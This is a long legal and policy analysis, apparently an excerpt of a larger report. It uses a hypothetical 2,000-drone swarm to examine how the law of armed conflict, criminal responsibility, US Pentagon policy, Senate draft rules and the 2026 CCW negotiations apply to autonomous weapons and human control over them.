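Even a swarm that obeys every limit will act on what people knew when they set those limits. Boulanin and colleagues emphasise that an attack's lawfulness depends on whether the user's assumptions about the target and its surroundings still hold after launch. A street that was empty when the commander set the limits may be full of people half an hour later. Boulanin and colleagues therefore doubt that limits on the weapon alone will be enough in most combat, and would require human supervision in all but the most static and predictable settings.

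Defenders of limits can reply that the commander should use shorter missions and smaller areas. If the nearest civilians are a distance *d* from an empty area and can travel at speed *v*, the area will stay empty for at least *d*/*v*. People 3 kilometres away would need 36 minutes to reach it walking at 5 kilometres an hour, or 4.5 minutes in a bus at 40 kilometres an hour. An hour-long limit could be reasonable for remote open country if reconnaissance had covered it well, but a limit near the town's roads might be valid for only a few minutes.

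The reply is sound, but it brings back much of the work that limits were supposed to save. Suppose the commander divides the area into 25 squares, each 4 kilometres on a side, and renews the permission to attack in each square every five minutes. That makes 300 permissions an hour, the same as the number of expected strikes. Each time, someone would have to look at fresh pictures of a whole square, which could take longer than checking a single target. The commander could use larger squares and longer periods in open country, so most of the extra work would come from the town and the roads around it.

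## One attack or thousands: legal duties and who answers

A commander who has to renew permission to attack 300 times an hour might prefer to judge the whole mission once, before launch. Whether the law allows this depends largely on what counts as an "attack". Many of the rules that protect civilians apply to each attack, and lawyers disagree about whether launching 2,000 drones is one attack or several hundred.

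### The rules in Additional Protocol I

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on wars between states, contains the main rules. Article 49 defines an attack as an act of violence against an adversary, whether offensive or defensive.

Articles 48 and 52, on distinction, allow attacks on objects only if they are military objectives. To qualify, an object must contribute effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". An enemy tank is military by nature, so a commander can classify it in advance with more confidence than a civilian truck that troops have borrowed for the day. But the military advantage requirement applies to tanks too, and destroying a burnt-out wreck normally offers no such advantage.

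Article 51 prohibits indiscriminate attacks, such as those that nobody aims at a specific military objective. It also contains the rule on proportionality.

Under the precautions in Article 57, "those who plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify the targets, choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and refrain from any attack that would be disproportionate. If it becomes apparent that the target is not military, or that the civilian harm would be excessive, the attacker must cancel or suspend the attack.

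More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but the United States, Israel, Iran and India have not. Similar rules bind them under customary law, which arises from the general practice of states and applies without a treaty. The 2005 list of customary rules from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) covers distinction (Rules 1 and 7), indiscriminate attacks (Rules 11 to 13), proportionality (Rule 14) and precautions (Rules 15 to 21), including the duty to cancel (Rule 19). The United States has criticised the methods behind the list but accepts distinction and proportionality as binding.

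### Is the launch one attack?

The United States has come closest to treating a whole launch as one attack. In UN talks on autonomous weapons, it argued in *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019) that a single firing might be only one part of an attack, and that merely activating a weapon might not be an attack. A later commentary (United States, 2020) lists, among the uses of autonomy, engaging targets that the commander did not know about when activating the weapon. The American position allows for the possibility that a swarm could fight for an hour as one attack, but doesn't establish it.

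Some treaty practice supports a broad reading. Ten other states, including the United Kingdom, France and Germany, have declared that military advantage must be assessed for the attack as a whole and not only for isolated parts of it, which assumes that an attack can have parts. Some older weapons also strike many targets after one launch. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, describes missiles that release guided submunitions over a group of targets, where each submunition picks its own target. But a human has selected that group, whereas in the 2,000-drone case nobody knows at launch where most of the target vehicles are.

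Counting each launch as one attack is a problem because the size of an attack then depends on how long the machine can operate. If drones could search a whole province for a month, one judgement on the first day would cover everything they did. Roff and Moyes resist such broad readings because the commander could foresee so little of what would happen.

At the other extreme, some experts at a workshop reported by SIPRI (2023) argued that "every shot is an attack". This definition seems too narrow. If one drone damages a tank and a second destroys it moments later, there would usually be nothing new to consider in a second legal assessment.

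ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) counts attacks by target instead. Each time an autonomous weapon selects and engages a specific person or object, with one strike or several at once, it carries out a separate attack. But each attack begins when a human activates the weapon, because no human makes a decision after that. The ICRC finds support in the treaty rules on mines, which apply from the moment someone lays the mine.

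On this reading, the operator in the 2,000-drone case starts about 300 attacks in the same second. Before launch, the commander must be satisfied that every strike the drones might make, anywhere in the area and at any time in the hour, would be lawful. This doesn't necessarily require anyone to look at each target. The ICRC thinks commanders can meet this duty only under strict limits, and it recommends using autonomous weapons only where no civilians are present, which would rule out the town.

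The ICRC's standard is more reasonably read as covering every foreseeable kind of strike than every possible strike. Foreseeable strikes would still include one on a bus in a town with bus traffic. A duty to ensure that every possible strike is lawful would prohibit any weapon that ever makes mistakes, but states generally agree that the law doesn't demand certainty, according to SIPRI. The law also sets no maximum failure rate.

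Dan Saxon objects to making every judgement in advance. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* (2016), he argues that larger and faster swarms will leave people as mere "programmers of the law", with almost no chance to reason about the law while the weapons operate. He wants designers to slow the weapons enough to allow that reasoning. Roff and Moyes want a new human order before each attack, given by someone at the tactical level and not by a distant headquarters.

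Kwik (2024), in *The Scope of an Autonomous Attack*, proposes a middle position that would group strikes into one attack if they are close enough together in time and space. The Asser Institute's *Balancing military and humanitarian interests* (2024) gives an example. At noon a commander activates an autonomous weapon against a tank platoon, and it fires seven shots at four tanks. At three o'clock it fires six shots at four tanks guarding a city's main routes. That makes thirteen shots, eight targets and two activations, but Kwik counts five attacks. Presumably the platoon counts as one attack because its tanks were together, and the other four tanks count as four because they were guarding different roads.

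In the 2,000-drone case, suppose the drones find 290 vehicles in open country, grouped in 20 columns, and ten more in separate streets of the town. Kwik's approach might then count about 30 attacks. An operator could spend two minutes judging each one, if they arrived at even intervals and the operator never paused. The count would be open to argument, because how close together targets must be to form one attack depends on the circumstances, but people could make about that many judgements.

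### Thirty deaths for 300 vehicles, or three for one

Whether the launch counts as one attack or many matters most for proportionality. Suppose the 290 strikes in open country endanger no civilians, while the ten in the town are each expected to kill three. The average across all 300 strikes is 0.1 expected civilian deaths per strike.

| What counts as one attack | Attacks in the mission | What the commander weighs for the town |
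|---|---|---|
| The whole launch | 1 | 30 deaths against 300 vehicles |
| Targets close together in time and place | About 30 | 3 deaths against one vehicle, ten times |
| Each target | 300 | 3 deaths against one vehicle, ten times |

The law gives no figure for "excessive". A commander might accept at most one civilian death for each vehicle destroyed. The launch as a whole is well within this limit, with 30 deaths for 300 vehicles, but each of the ten strikes in the town exceeds it when judged separately. The same is true for any limit between 0.1 and 3 deaths per vehicle.

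Averaging also has the perverse effect of allowing more deaths in the town when the drones find more targets elsewhere. With a limit of one death per vehicle, each strike in the town could kill 30 people without putting the launch as a whole over the limit. If the drones found another 300 vehicles in the open country, each strike in the town could kill 60. Yet the strikes in open country don't make the deaths in the town any more necessary. The commander could leave out the town and still destroy 290 vehicles without killing a civilian, so the choice is between destroying ten more vehicles and sparing 30 lives.

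A supporter of the one-attack reading could reply that Article 57 would still protect the town, since it requires every feasible step to reduce civilian harm. For example, the drones might wait until a vehicle leaves its street. But if no such step is feasible, the average would allow all ten strikes.

A better argument for looking beyond the single vehicle is that its value depends on the others. Suppose the ten vehicles in the town are the brigade's air defences. Destroying one might achieve little, while destroying all ten might let friendly aircraft fly over the area. The ICRC accepts that a commander may consider this when several strikes serve one composite objective, and gives the example of an attack on the radars of an air-defence system. The commander could then value each strike in the town by what it contributes to defeating the air defences, but couldn't also count the destruction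 of a tank 15 kilometres away towards that value.

### Ten vehicles in ten streets

Article 51(5)(a) classes an attack by bombardment as indiscriminate if the attacker treats several "clearly separated and distinct" military objectives in a city, town or village as a single objective. The drafters had in mind the area bombing of the Second World War, in which air forces levelled whole districts to destroy the factories and railways scattered through them.

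How this rule applies to a swarm is unsettled. SIPRI (2021) asks whether it stops a commander from programming a weapon to attack several distinct targets in one mission without further authorisation, or whether that is acceptable if the targets belong to a larger, coherent objective. Defenders of the swarm can point out that it is the opposite of area bombing, because each drone hits one vehicle and leaves the rest of the street standing, so the swarm physically treats the ten vehicles separately.

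That is a good answer if somebody has also judged each target separately. But a commander who defends the deaths by averaging them across the targets is treating those targets as one, even though each was hit separately. When states negotiated the Protocol, the American delegation took "clearly separated" to mean at least far enough apart for an attacker to strike each objective separately. Drones can strike almost any two vehicles separately, so their precision strengthens the case for judging each one.

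The ban applies only to towns and similar concentrations of civilians, so it does not stop a commander from treating a column of tanks in an empty valley as one target. The most defensible reading therefore seems to be that a commander may judge targets as a group in open country but must judge each vehicle in a town separately. States outside the Protocol cannot easily avoid the ban. The ICRC lists it as customary Rule 13, and the United States has joined a treaty on mines and booby-traps that contains the same rule.

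### When it becomes apparent

The duty to cancel or suspend an attack also depends on what counts as one attack. Suppose the operator sees, halfway through the hour, that a drone is about to hit a bus. If each target is a separate attack, Article 57 plainly requires the operator to stop that strike, and the others may continue. If the whole launch is one attack, its objective is still a brigade, and one bus may not make the total harm excessive. On a mechanical reading, the duty to cancel might then never arise. The attacker would still have to take "constant care" to spare civilians, because the same article imposes that duty throughout military operations, but it is odd for a reading of the law to rely on such a vague rule in so clear a case.

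Article 57 doesn't specify who must cancel an attack. The United Kingdom declared when it joined the Protocol that the duty extends only to people with the authority and practical possibility to do so. An operator with a hold-fire button has the authority, but not the practical possibility if the enemy is jamming the link.

States disagree about whether a human must be able to intervene. Several read the duty as requiring human involvement during the attack. According to SIPRI, Germany has argued that a human need not exercise physical control at all times, and that a weapon may deactivate itself. Others stress that the law requires only precautions feasible in the circumstances.

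The words "if it becomes apparent" create a further difficulty, because a commander who has nobody watching the attack will notice little. Allowing ignorance as an excuse would defeat the purpose of the duty. The ICRC argues that instructions given in advance are not enough, because the duty continues during the attack. Like Human Rights Watch, it also rejects speed as an excuse for failing to take precautions. The law may require the commander to choose a weapon that allows human intervention if using one is feasible.

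In the 2,000-drone case, this argument would apply to a commander who had ten trained reviewers available but used a single operator. The argument is weaker if the reviewers were urgently needed elsewhere, because what is feasible depends on military as well as humanitarian needs.

Releasing a swarm in stages raises the question of whether resuming after a pause counts as a new attack. SIPRI notes that a new attack presumably requires a new legal assessment, while resuming a suspended one may not. The distinction is harder to draw if the operator changes the target profile during the pause. It should matter little to the commander, because the pause was meant to check whether the original judgement still held.

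### Who plans and who decides

Article 57 requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to take precautions, but it is not obvious who those people are when a swarm attacks. SIPRI reports that some states and experts want a single person, usually the commander who authorises the activation, to be responsible for the legal judgements, while others accept that many people in the chain of command can share them. The United States takes a version of the second view, in which one person might decide whether a precaution is feasible while another carries it out. Critics reply that dividing responsibility leaves no one fully responsible.

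Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argues that people select a target in stages, gradually narrowing a pool of candidates. This fits military practice well. The commander in the 2,000-drone case has already done much of the selecting by choosing the brigade, the area and the type of vehicle. But a bus may be mistaken for a target at the last stage, when the selection narrows from "armoured vehicles in the town" to a specific object in a specific street.

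The operator's legal position depends heavily on how the controls are designed. An operator who must approve each strike decides on an attack each time, and so takes on the duties of Article 57 up to 300 times an hour. An operator who can only veto strikes has fewer decisions to answer for, but may still have to cancel an attack. If the operator only starts the swarm on the commander's order and then loses contact, the commander has made nearly all the decisions.

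### A bus, a jammed link and a criminal court

Suppose 40 minutes into the mission, a drone in the town mistakes a bus for an armoured vehicle and kills nine passengers. An enemy jammer had cut the drone's radio link five minutes earlier. The operator was checking a column in open country at the time and could not have seen or stopped the strike.

The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians or to launch an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. Under Article 30, a person must normally have meant to cause a result or known that it would occur in the ordinary course of events. The court's judges have interpreted such knowledge as near certainty, so knowingly taking a risk isn't enough.

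Taking such a risk without justification is recklessness. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the forces besieging Sarajevo, and held that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. Roff and Moyes report the argument that recklessness may be the most a commander could be guilty of, but they go too far when they add that international law has no framework for prosecuting it. Still, the standard varies from court to court, and the United States, Russia and China have not joined the Rome Statute.

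Mistakes rarely lead to war crimes charges, even when people control every shot. On 3 October 2015 the crew of an American gunship mistook a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for a building held by the Taliban and destroyed it, killing 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 people but charged nobody with a crime. The general who presented the findings said the term "war crimes" was typically reserved for intentional acts.

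The operator who never saw the bus did not intend to hit it, and was reckless only if he or she knew something about the software that made the launch unreasonable. The commander has a weaker defence. Suppose the commander knows that the software is wrong in 2 per cent of strikes, independently each time, and that every wrong strike hits a civilian vehicle. The chance of hitting civilians by mistake is then 2 per cent for any one strike, 18 per cent for the ten strikes in the town, and 99.8 per cent for the whole mission.

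A commander who describes the mission as one attack, to make 30 deaths look proportionate, therefore allows a prosecutor to use the last of these figures. Across 300 strikes, a small risk of hitting civilians in each strike becomes a near certainty that the swarm will hit some. No court has ruled on such an argument, and it would not be enough to convict by itself, because the prosecutor would still have to prove that the commander meant to attack civilians or knew the harm would be clearly excessive. But the commander would find it hard to call the errors unforeseen.

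The commander could not blame the drone either. Paola Gaeta, a professor of international law, argues that the user of an intelligent weapon always carries out the physical act behind a war crime of this kind, even when the weapon attacks a target nobody intended. A court would still need proof of the user's state of mind.

### Command responsibility without subordinates

Commanders can also be guilty because of what their forces do. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is criminally responsible for crimes by forces under his or her effective command and control if:

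1. the commander knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that the forces were committing or about to commit them;
2. the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress them, or to refer them for investigation; and
3. the crimes resulted from a failure to exercise proper control.

Article 28 holds a commander responsible only if someone under their command has committed a crime. The states that drafted it had human subordinates in mind, and a drone cannot commit a crime because it has no intent or knowledge in the legal sense. A commander who ignored warnings about a swarm might meet the "should have known" standard, which is easier to meet than intent, but would not be responsible under Article 28 if the operator was also innocent, because there would be no underlying crime. The article would apply if the operator had deliberately sent drones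 after civilians and the commander had let it happen.

Peter Margulies, an American law professor, has proposed extending command responsibility to autonomous weapons, so that commanders would have to monitor and adjust them continually. Roff and Moyes prefer to treat the weapons as tools. They argue that treating a weapon as a subordinate moves lawyers away from the human judgement that existing law requires. Roff's comparison with the navy's marine mammals suggests another approach, since a handler can be guilty of dereliction of duty for failing to train or care for the animal properly. This looks more promising than stretching Article 28, because dereliction concerns what the human failed to do and doesn't require the animal to have committed a crime.

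### What the state owes

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even if no individual is guilty of a crime. Article 91 of the Protocol makes a party to the conflict liable to pay compensation for violations. A claim over the bus would not need to identify the person at fault.

According to SIPRI, states and experts broadly agree that an unintended strike does not break the law if it came from a fault that no one intended or foresaw and the attacker took due care. A military that had measured a 2 per cent error rate would have trouble showing that no one foresaw the fault. To assess due care, an investigator could check whether the commander had the kinds of information that the experts thought a user needs, including what the weapon might attack, what affects its performance, how the user can intervene and how likely it is to misidentify a target.

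Even then, the victims may have no court that can hear their case. After the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. The two governments settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting liability. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", which would hold states accountable for serious harm from autonomous weapons even when no individual acted wilfully. This could help the families of the bus passengers, but it would not establish whether anyone deserved blame.

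### Sparrow's responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that sometimes nobody would deserve it. He starts from the principle that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. When an autonomous weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime, he considers three candidates:

1. The programmers may have warned that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. The more it learns and chooses for itself, the less they can predict or control what it does.
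2. The commander ordered the weapon's use, but if it really chooses its own targets, the order doesn't determine whom it kills. Sparrow thinks it would be unfair to blame the commander for those choices.
3. The machine cannot be punished in any meaningful sense, because it cannot suffer.

Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical. He compares them to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control fully but are not fully responsible for what they do.

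His argument is strongest for a weapon whose choices nobody could have anticipated. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, also say that unexpected behaviour from interacting parts makes it much harder to assign responsibility. A swarm that coordinates through emergent behaviour might be such a weapon. The drone that hit the bus is not a good example, because testers had measured what its software did and a commander could expect it.

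One reply to Sparrow is that people are to blame for the launch itself if they cannot predict what the weapon will do. Someone who fires a rifle blindly into a crowd is to blame even though he did not choose the victim. The ICRC similarly thinks that, under the law, users launch an indiscriminate attack if they activate an autonomous weapon without knowing whether objects other than enemy military vehicles could trigger it. It also thinks that complex swarms based on machine learning would probably be indiscriminate by nature if their behaviour is emergent, because a commander could not reasonably anticipate their effects.

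This reply deals well with recklessness, but not with cases where nobody was reckless. Suppose the engineers tested thoroughly, the commander kept within the tested conditions, and the drone hit the bus because of a fault that no reasonable test would have found. Then there may be nobody to blame. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued in 2016 that this need not rule out the weapon. They think the crucial question is whether it distributes the risks of war fairly, and that governments have a duty to regulate its design. They could add that people accept blameless deaths from other machines, although passengers on a bus in a war zone have usually agreed to much less than passengers on an airliner.

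Others would close gaps by assigning duties in advance, though whether this works depends on who gets which duty. Marcus Schulzke has argued that the people who limit what a weapon can do should share responsibility for what it does, as the superiors who limit a soldier's choices already do. The United States' *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020) proposes procedures and doctrine that set standards for commanders and operators, so that domestic law can hold them accountable. A commander who broke such a standard could be punished without proof of intent to harm civilians.

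### The moral crumple zone

The person at the controls is the easiest to assign a duty to. When an automated system fails, that person often takes the blame even though they had little control over it. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the blamed operator similarly protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

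One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested it was closed, because the light showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent. Much of the early blame fell on the operators.

A later case shows how unevenly the law can treat those involved. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, after its software repeatedly failed to classify her correctly. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver had been looking at her phone and was partly to blame, but Uber had chosen to rely on one person to stay alert while software drove.

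The operator in the 2,000-drone case has a similar job. After the bus is hit, investigators will find that the operator was on duty, had a stop button and did not press it. Zampaglione and colleagues describe how automation can act as a "moral buffer" that weakens people's sense of responsibility. An operator might therefore feel less responsible than a pilot would but still receive more of the blame.

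Requiring approval could make this worse if nothing else changes. Suppose the link had worked and the operator had approved the strike on the bus after a 12-second look. The log would record a human decision, and the operator would appear to be the person who "decided upon" the attack, while the commander who allotted 12 seconds per target might not appear in the log.

A fair assignment of duties would depend on what each person could know and change. The engineers would answer for the tests and for reporting the error rate honestly. The operator would answer for strikes that he or she could see in time to stop. The strike on the bus was not one of these, so the operator would only have to give an accurate account of what happened. The commander chose to include the town, knew that the enemy might jam the link, and approved the rule for drones that lost contact. Under a different rule, the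 drone would have held its fire over the town for the last five minutes before it reached the bus.

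## What governments require and what they have left open

The commander in the bus case chose what drones would do when they lost contact, but a government could make that choice in advance for all its forces, or agree on a rule with other governments. It could also limit how many armed drones one person may direct. None of the main policies and proposals sets such a limit. Most call for "appropriate" human judgement or control, and officials would have to decide what that means for one operator with 2,000 drones.

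### The Pentagon's directive

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012, sets out American policy. The 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for UN talks, the US government called it a flexible term and said that no single level of judgement suits every weapon.

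The directive therefore doesn't require a person to approve each strike. A commander who studied the area, set the limits and launched the drones could argue that they had exercised enough judgement. Breaking Defense reported in 2023 that the directive also doesn't "prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

It does require a weapon to finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator for further input. The controls must also give clear feedback on what the system is doing. A display like the one at Fort Campbell, which lost track of drones as they fell in the wind, would probably not meet this requirement. Testers must look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", which matters more for a swarm than for a single drone.

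### Which swarms need a senior review

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before forces use them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. The officials check the design, the tests, the training, the risk to people and objects that are not targets, and whether lawyers have reviewed the weapon.

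A weapon that attacks only targets an operator has selected counts as semi-autonomous and doesn't need this review. If the operator in the 2,000-drone case had to approve all 300 strikes, the swarm would probably qualify, because software may find and rank targets as long as a person decides which to attack. The directive sets no minimum time for that decision, so the swarm could skip the senior review even though its operator has only 12 seconds per strike. A swarm that attacks by itself would need the review even in an empty desert. The exemption would no longer apply if the drones could ever attack without approval, for example after losing contact with the operator.

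A swarm without approvals should need the full review, although a developer might argue that it is semi-autonomous because the commander selected the brigade. The directive allows an operator to select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general class of targets or a particular model of tank. The order in the 2,000-drone case names a brigade, but the software looks for armoured vehicles and may be unable to identify whose they are, so in practice the drones would be attacking a class of target.

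Some supervised defensive weapons are also exempt, including those that protect bases and crewed ships from sudden or massed attacks. The exemption would not cover a swarm sent out to find and destroy a brigade.

Under the directive, an approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially, but not if only the number of units changes. A force could therefore win approval for a swarm of 20 drones and then argue that 2,000 drones with the same software are the same weapon, although the larger swarm has far more ways for drones to interact. Reviewers could respond that the larger swarm has a different mission, but the directive does not require them to.

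The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. Congress included a section on notification of such waivers in its defense act for fiscal year 2026 (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*).

Outsiders know little about how the reviews work in practice. In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through one, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). In August 2023 an official said the process had started but would not give details. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) described the Pentagon as still "largely unforthcoming" in June 2026. Outsiders therefore cannot say what level of judgement the reviewers would consider appropriate for a large swarm.

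### The update ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also directs national security agencies to adopt AI faster and remove unnecessary barriers to its use. The update was due by 3 September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it. The 2023 text remains the best public guide to what reviewers must check.

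The memorandum requires military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action as needed. An operator with a good display and a stop command might be able to do this for 2,000 drones until an enemy jammed the link. The definition leaves open whether control can lapse for part of a mission. For swarms built to keep fighting when jammed, this is the most important question to answer.

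There is also a dispute over what the directive should cover. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that officials still look for autonomy in the drone, even though the software that commands many drones increasingly makes the decision to strike. Suppose this software picks 300 vehicles as targets and sends each location to a drone, which only has to fly there and explode. Because the software selected the targets without a person, the whole system is an autonomous weapon, but an official who examined only the drone could miss this. CSIS would count any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention as an autonomous weapon, whether it runs on a drone or commands one.

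This clarification would be useful, particularly for the orchestrator software the Pentagon is now buying. But CSIS also suggests covering any AI agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which could include software that only sorts intelligence for human analysts. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the definitions instead of replacing them.

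*Trump's AI mandate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece published in the week of the deadline, argued that better definitions would not be enough and that designers should build human control into the weapons. In a swarm, this could mean drones that hold fire whenever they lose the operator's signal. Only a requirement of this kind would determine what happened over the town once the link failed, because a definition only determines which weapons are reviewed.

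### The Senate committee's rules

The Pentagon can rewrite or waive its own directive, but it could not rewrite or waive a law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee included rules on autonomous weapons in its draft of the annual defence bill. The draft would ban lethal force by such weapons "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). It would also establish a policy to "maximize uses" of the technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

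The committee tried to make "appropriate" more specific. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, receive enough data to monitor it, and intervene or end its attack. The weapon would need a fail-safe that allows manual control, and it would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

A stop command would meet part of this while the radio link lasted. Manual control makes less sense for a swarm, because an operator who took over one drone would leave the other 1,999 flying autonomously. The record-keeping requirement could be the most valuable, because after the strike on the bus, investigators could see what the software had detected and its confidence level. The draft would also create a database of failures and near misses, which could show commanders how often the software is wrong in combat.

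Much of the committee's text follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The bill shows how hard the central phrase is to define. It divides weapons into two "levels of human judgment", but the levels describe how dangerous a failure would be. The first covers weapons that pose little or no risk to human life, and the second covers weapons that pose moderate to high risk. The 2,000 drones would clearly be at the second level, but the bill doesn't specify what more their operator must do than the operator of a safer weapon.

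The bill also requires personnel to "consistently monitor" autonomous weapons in use. One person might be able to comply by watching a map if the whole swarm counts as one weapon, but could not if each drone counts separately.

The question could become irrelevant, because the defence secretary could exempt a weapon that nobody continuously monitors if a review found it safer and more reliable than approved alternatives under continuous supervision. The secretary would have to notify the congressional defence committees, and any one of them could block the exemption by objecting within 30 days. There is a reasonable case for allowing exemptions, because if unsupervised software made fewer mistakes, requiring an operator could lead to more deaths. But the review's result would depend on which alternatives it considered. A swarm might look safe compared with one whose operator has 12 seconds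 per strike, but much less safe compared with one that has 15 people checking targets. An exempt weapon would still be subject to the ban on lethal force without appropriate human judgement.

The committee approved the whole defence bill by 18 votes to 9, after its House counterpart had approved a different version by 44 to 12. Both chambers then had to pass their bills, agree on a common text and send it to the president, according to MeriTalk. The House version separately requires updates to the policy on autonomous weapons, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*.

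It is unclear what happened to the Senate provisions after that. The same draft would let the Pentagon create a new command for autonomous systems. The memo of 30 November that Vincent obtained still treats such legislation as uncertain, which suggests the bill had not yet become law. The memo gives the command's mission as rapidly building affordable unmanned forces and "winning the cost exchange". The mission statement, as Vincent quotes it, does not mention human judgement.

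### Two more years in Geneva

An American law would bind only American forces. The main international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons considered excessively injurious or indiscriminate. Members add rules on particular weapons through protocols, most recently in 2003. They decide by consensus, so any member can block a new protocol.

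A group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons under the treaty since 2017. In the group's 2023 report, all members accepted that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the "duration, geographical scope, and scale" of its operation. Drafts from 2024 and 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines "judgment", the term the United States prefers, with "control", the term campaigners want.

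"Scale" is the closest the group has come to a limit on numbers. It could refer to how many drones take part, how many strikes they make or how much ground they cover. The term sets no maximum, so a government could say it had limited the scale of the 2,000-drone mission simply because it could have sent more.

On 29 October 2026 the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted on a resolution urging CCW members to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". In *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, Løvold (2026) reports that 163 countries voted in favour and nine abstained. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against. The vote shows that few governments oppose negotiations in principle, but the 163 don't necessarily want a ban, or even a binding treaty, because an "instrument" can be voluntary.

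The decision fell to the treaty's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador chosen to chair one of its main committees, had proposed 15 days of negotiations in 2027 and another 15 in 2028, ending with a draft protocol. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had asked for a faster schedule, with 25 days of talks and a draft protocol in 2027, according to Jurist.

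The conference kept the two-year timetable Schialer had proposed but not his protocol. The expert group will "elaborate an international instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide whether it will be binding only after it has been drafted. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called the decision a "significant step forward". The campaign group Stop Killer Robots criticised the mandate as diluted.

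The United States wanted voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and said that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. In an earlier paper, it argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

China has taken a narrower position than either side. In a 2022 paper it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described as lethal, free of human intervention throughout their operation, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A weapon seems to need all five features to count as unacceptable. If so, the 2,000 drones would be acceptable as long as they had a working stop button, even if the operator could see very little.

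European governments have mostly supported new rules but disagreed about how much to prohibit. Austria, Belgium and Ireland belong to the group of seven. Norway called in October for a strong mandate to negotiate "prohibitions and regulations". In 2022, France, Germany and five other European states suggested banning only weapons that operate completely outside a responsible human chain of command, and regulating the rest. That ban would not cover a swarm launched by a commander, even if nobody could contact it afterwards.

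During the conference, Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the same 98 more cautiously, as states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. The count comes from an organisation that wants a treaty, and it is well below the 163 votes in October. The 98 are still a large group of governments that could negotiate elsewhere if the talks fail.

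### What the Red Cross would prohibit

The ICRC has the most specific of the prominent proposals. Since 2021 it has asked states to ban two kinds of autonomous weapon: those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. It would allow others under four sorts of restriction:

- **Targets:** only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks.
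- **Scale:** limits on how long, how widely and how intensively forces use the weapon, so that a human can judge and control each specific attack.
- **Situations:** only places without civilians or civilian objects.
- **Supervision:** a human who can intervene in time and switch the weapon off.

In open country, the 2,000-drone mission might comply. Armoured vehicles are military by nature, and the ban on targeting people presumably doesn't cover a tank just because it has a crew. But a swarm that coordinates in ways nobody can explain would probably fall under the first ban. The restriction on situations would keep the drones out of the town unless humans selected the targets. A jammed radio link would breach the requirement for supervision wherever the drones were.

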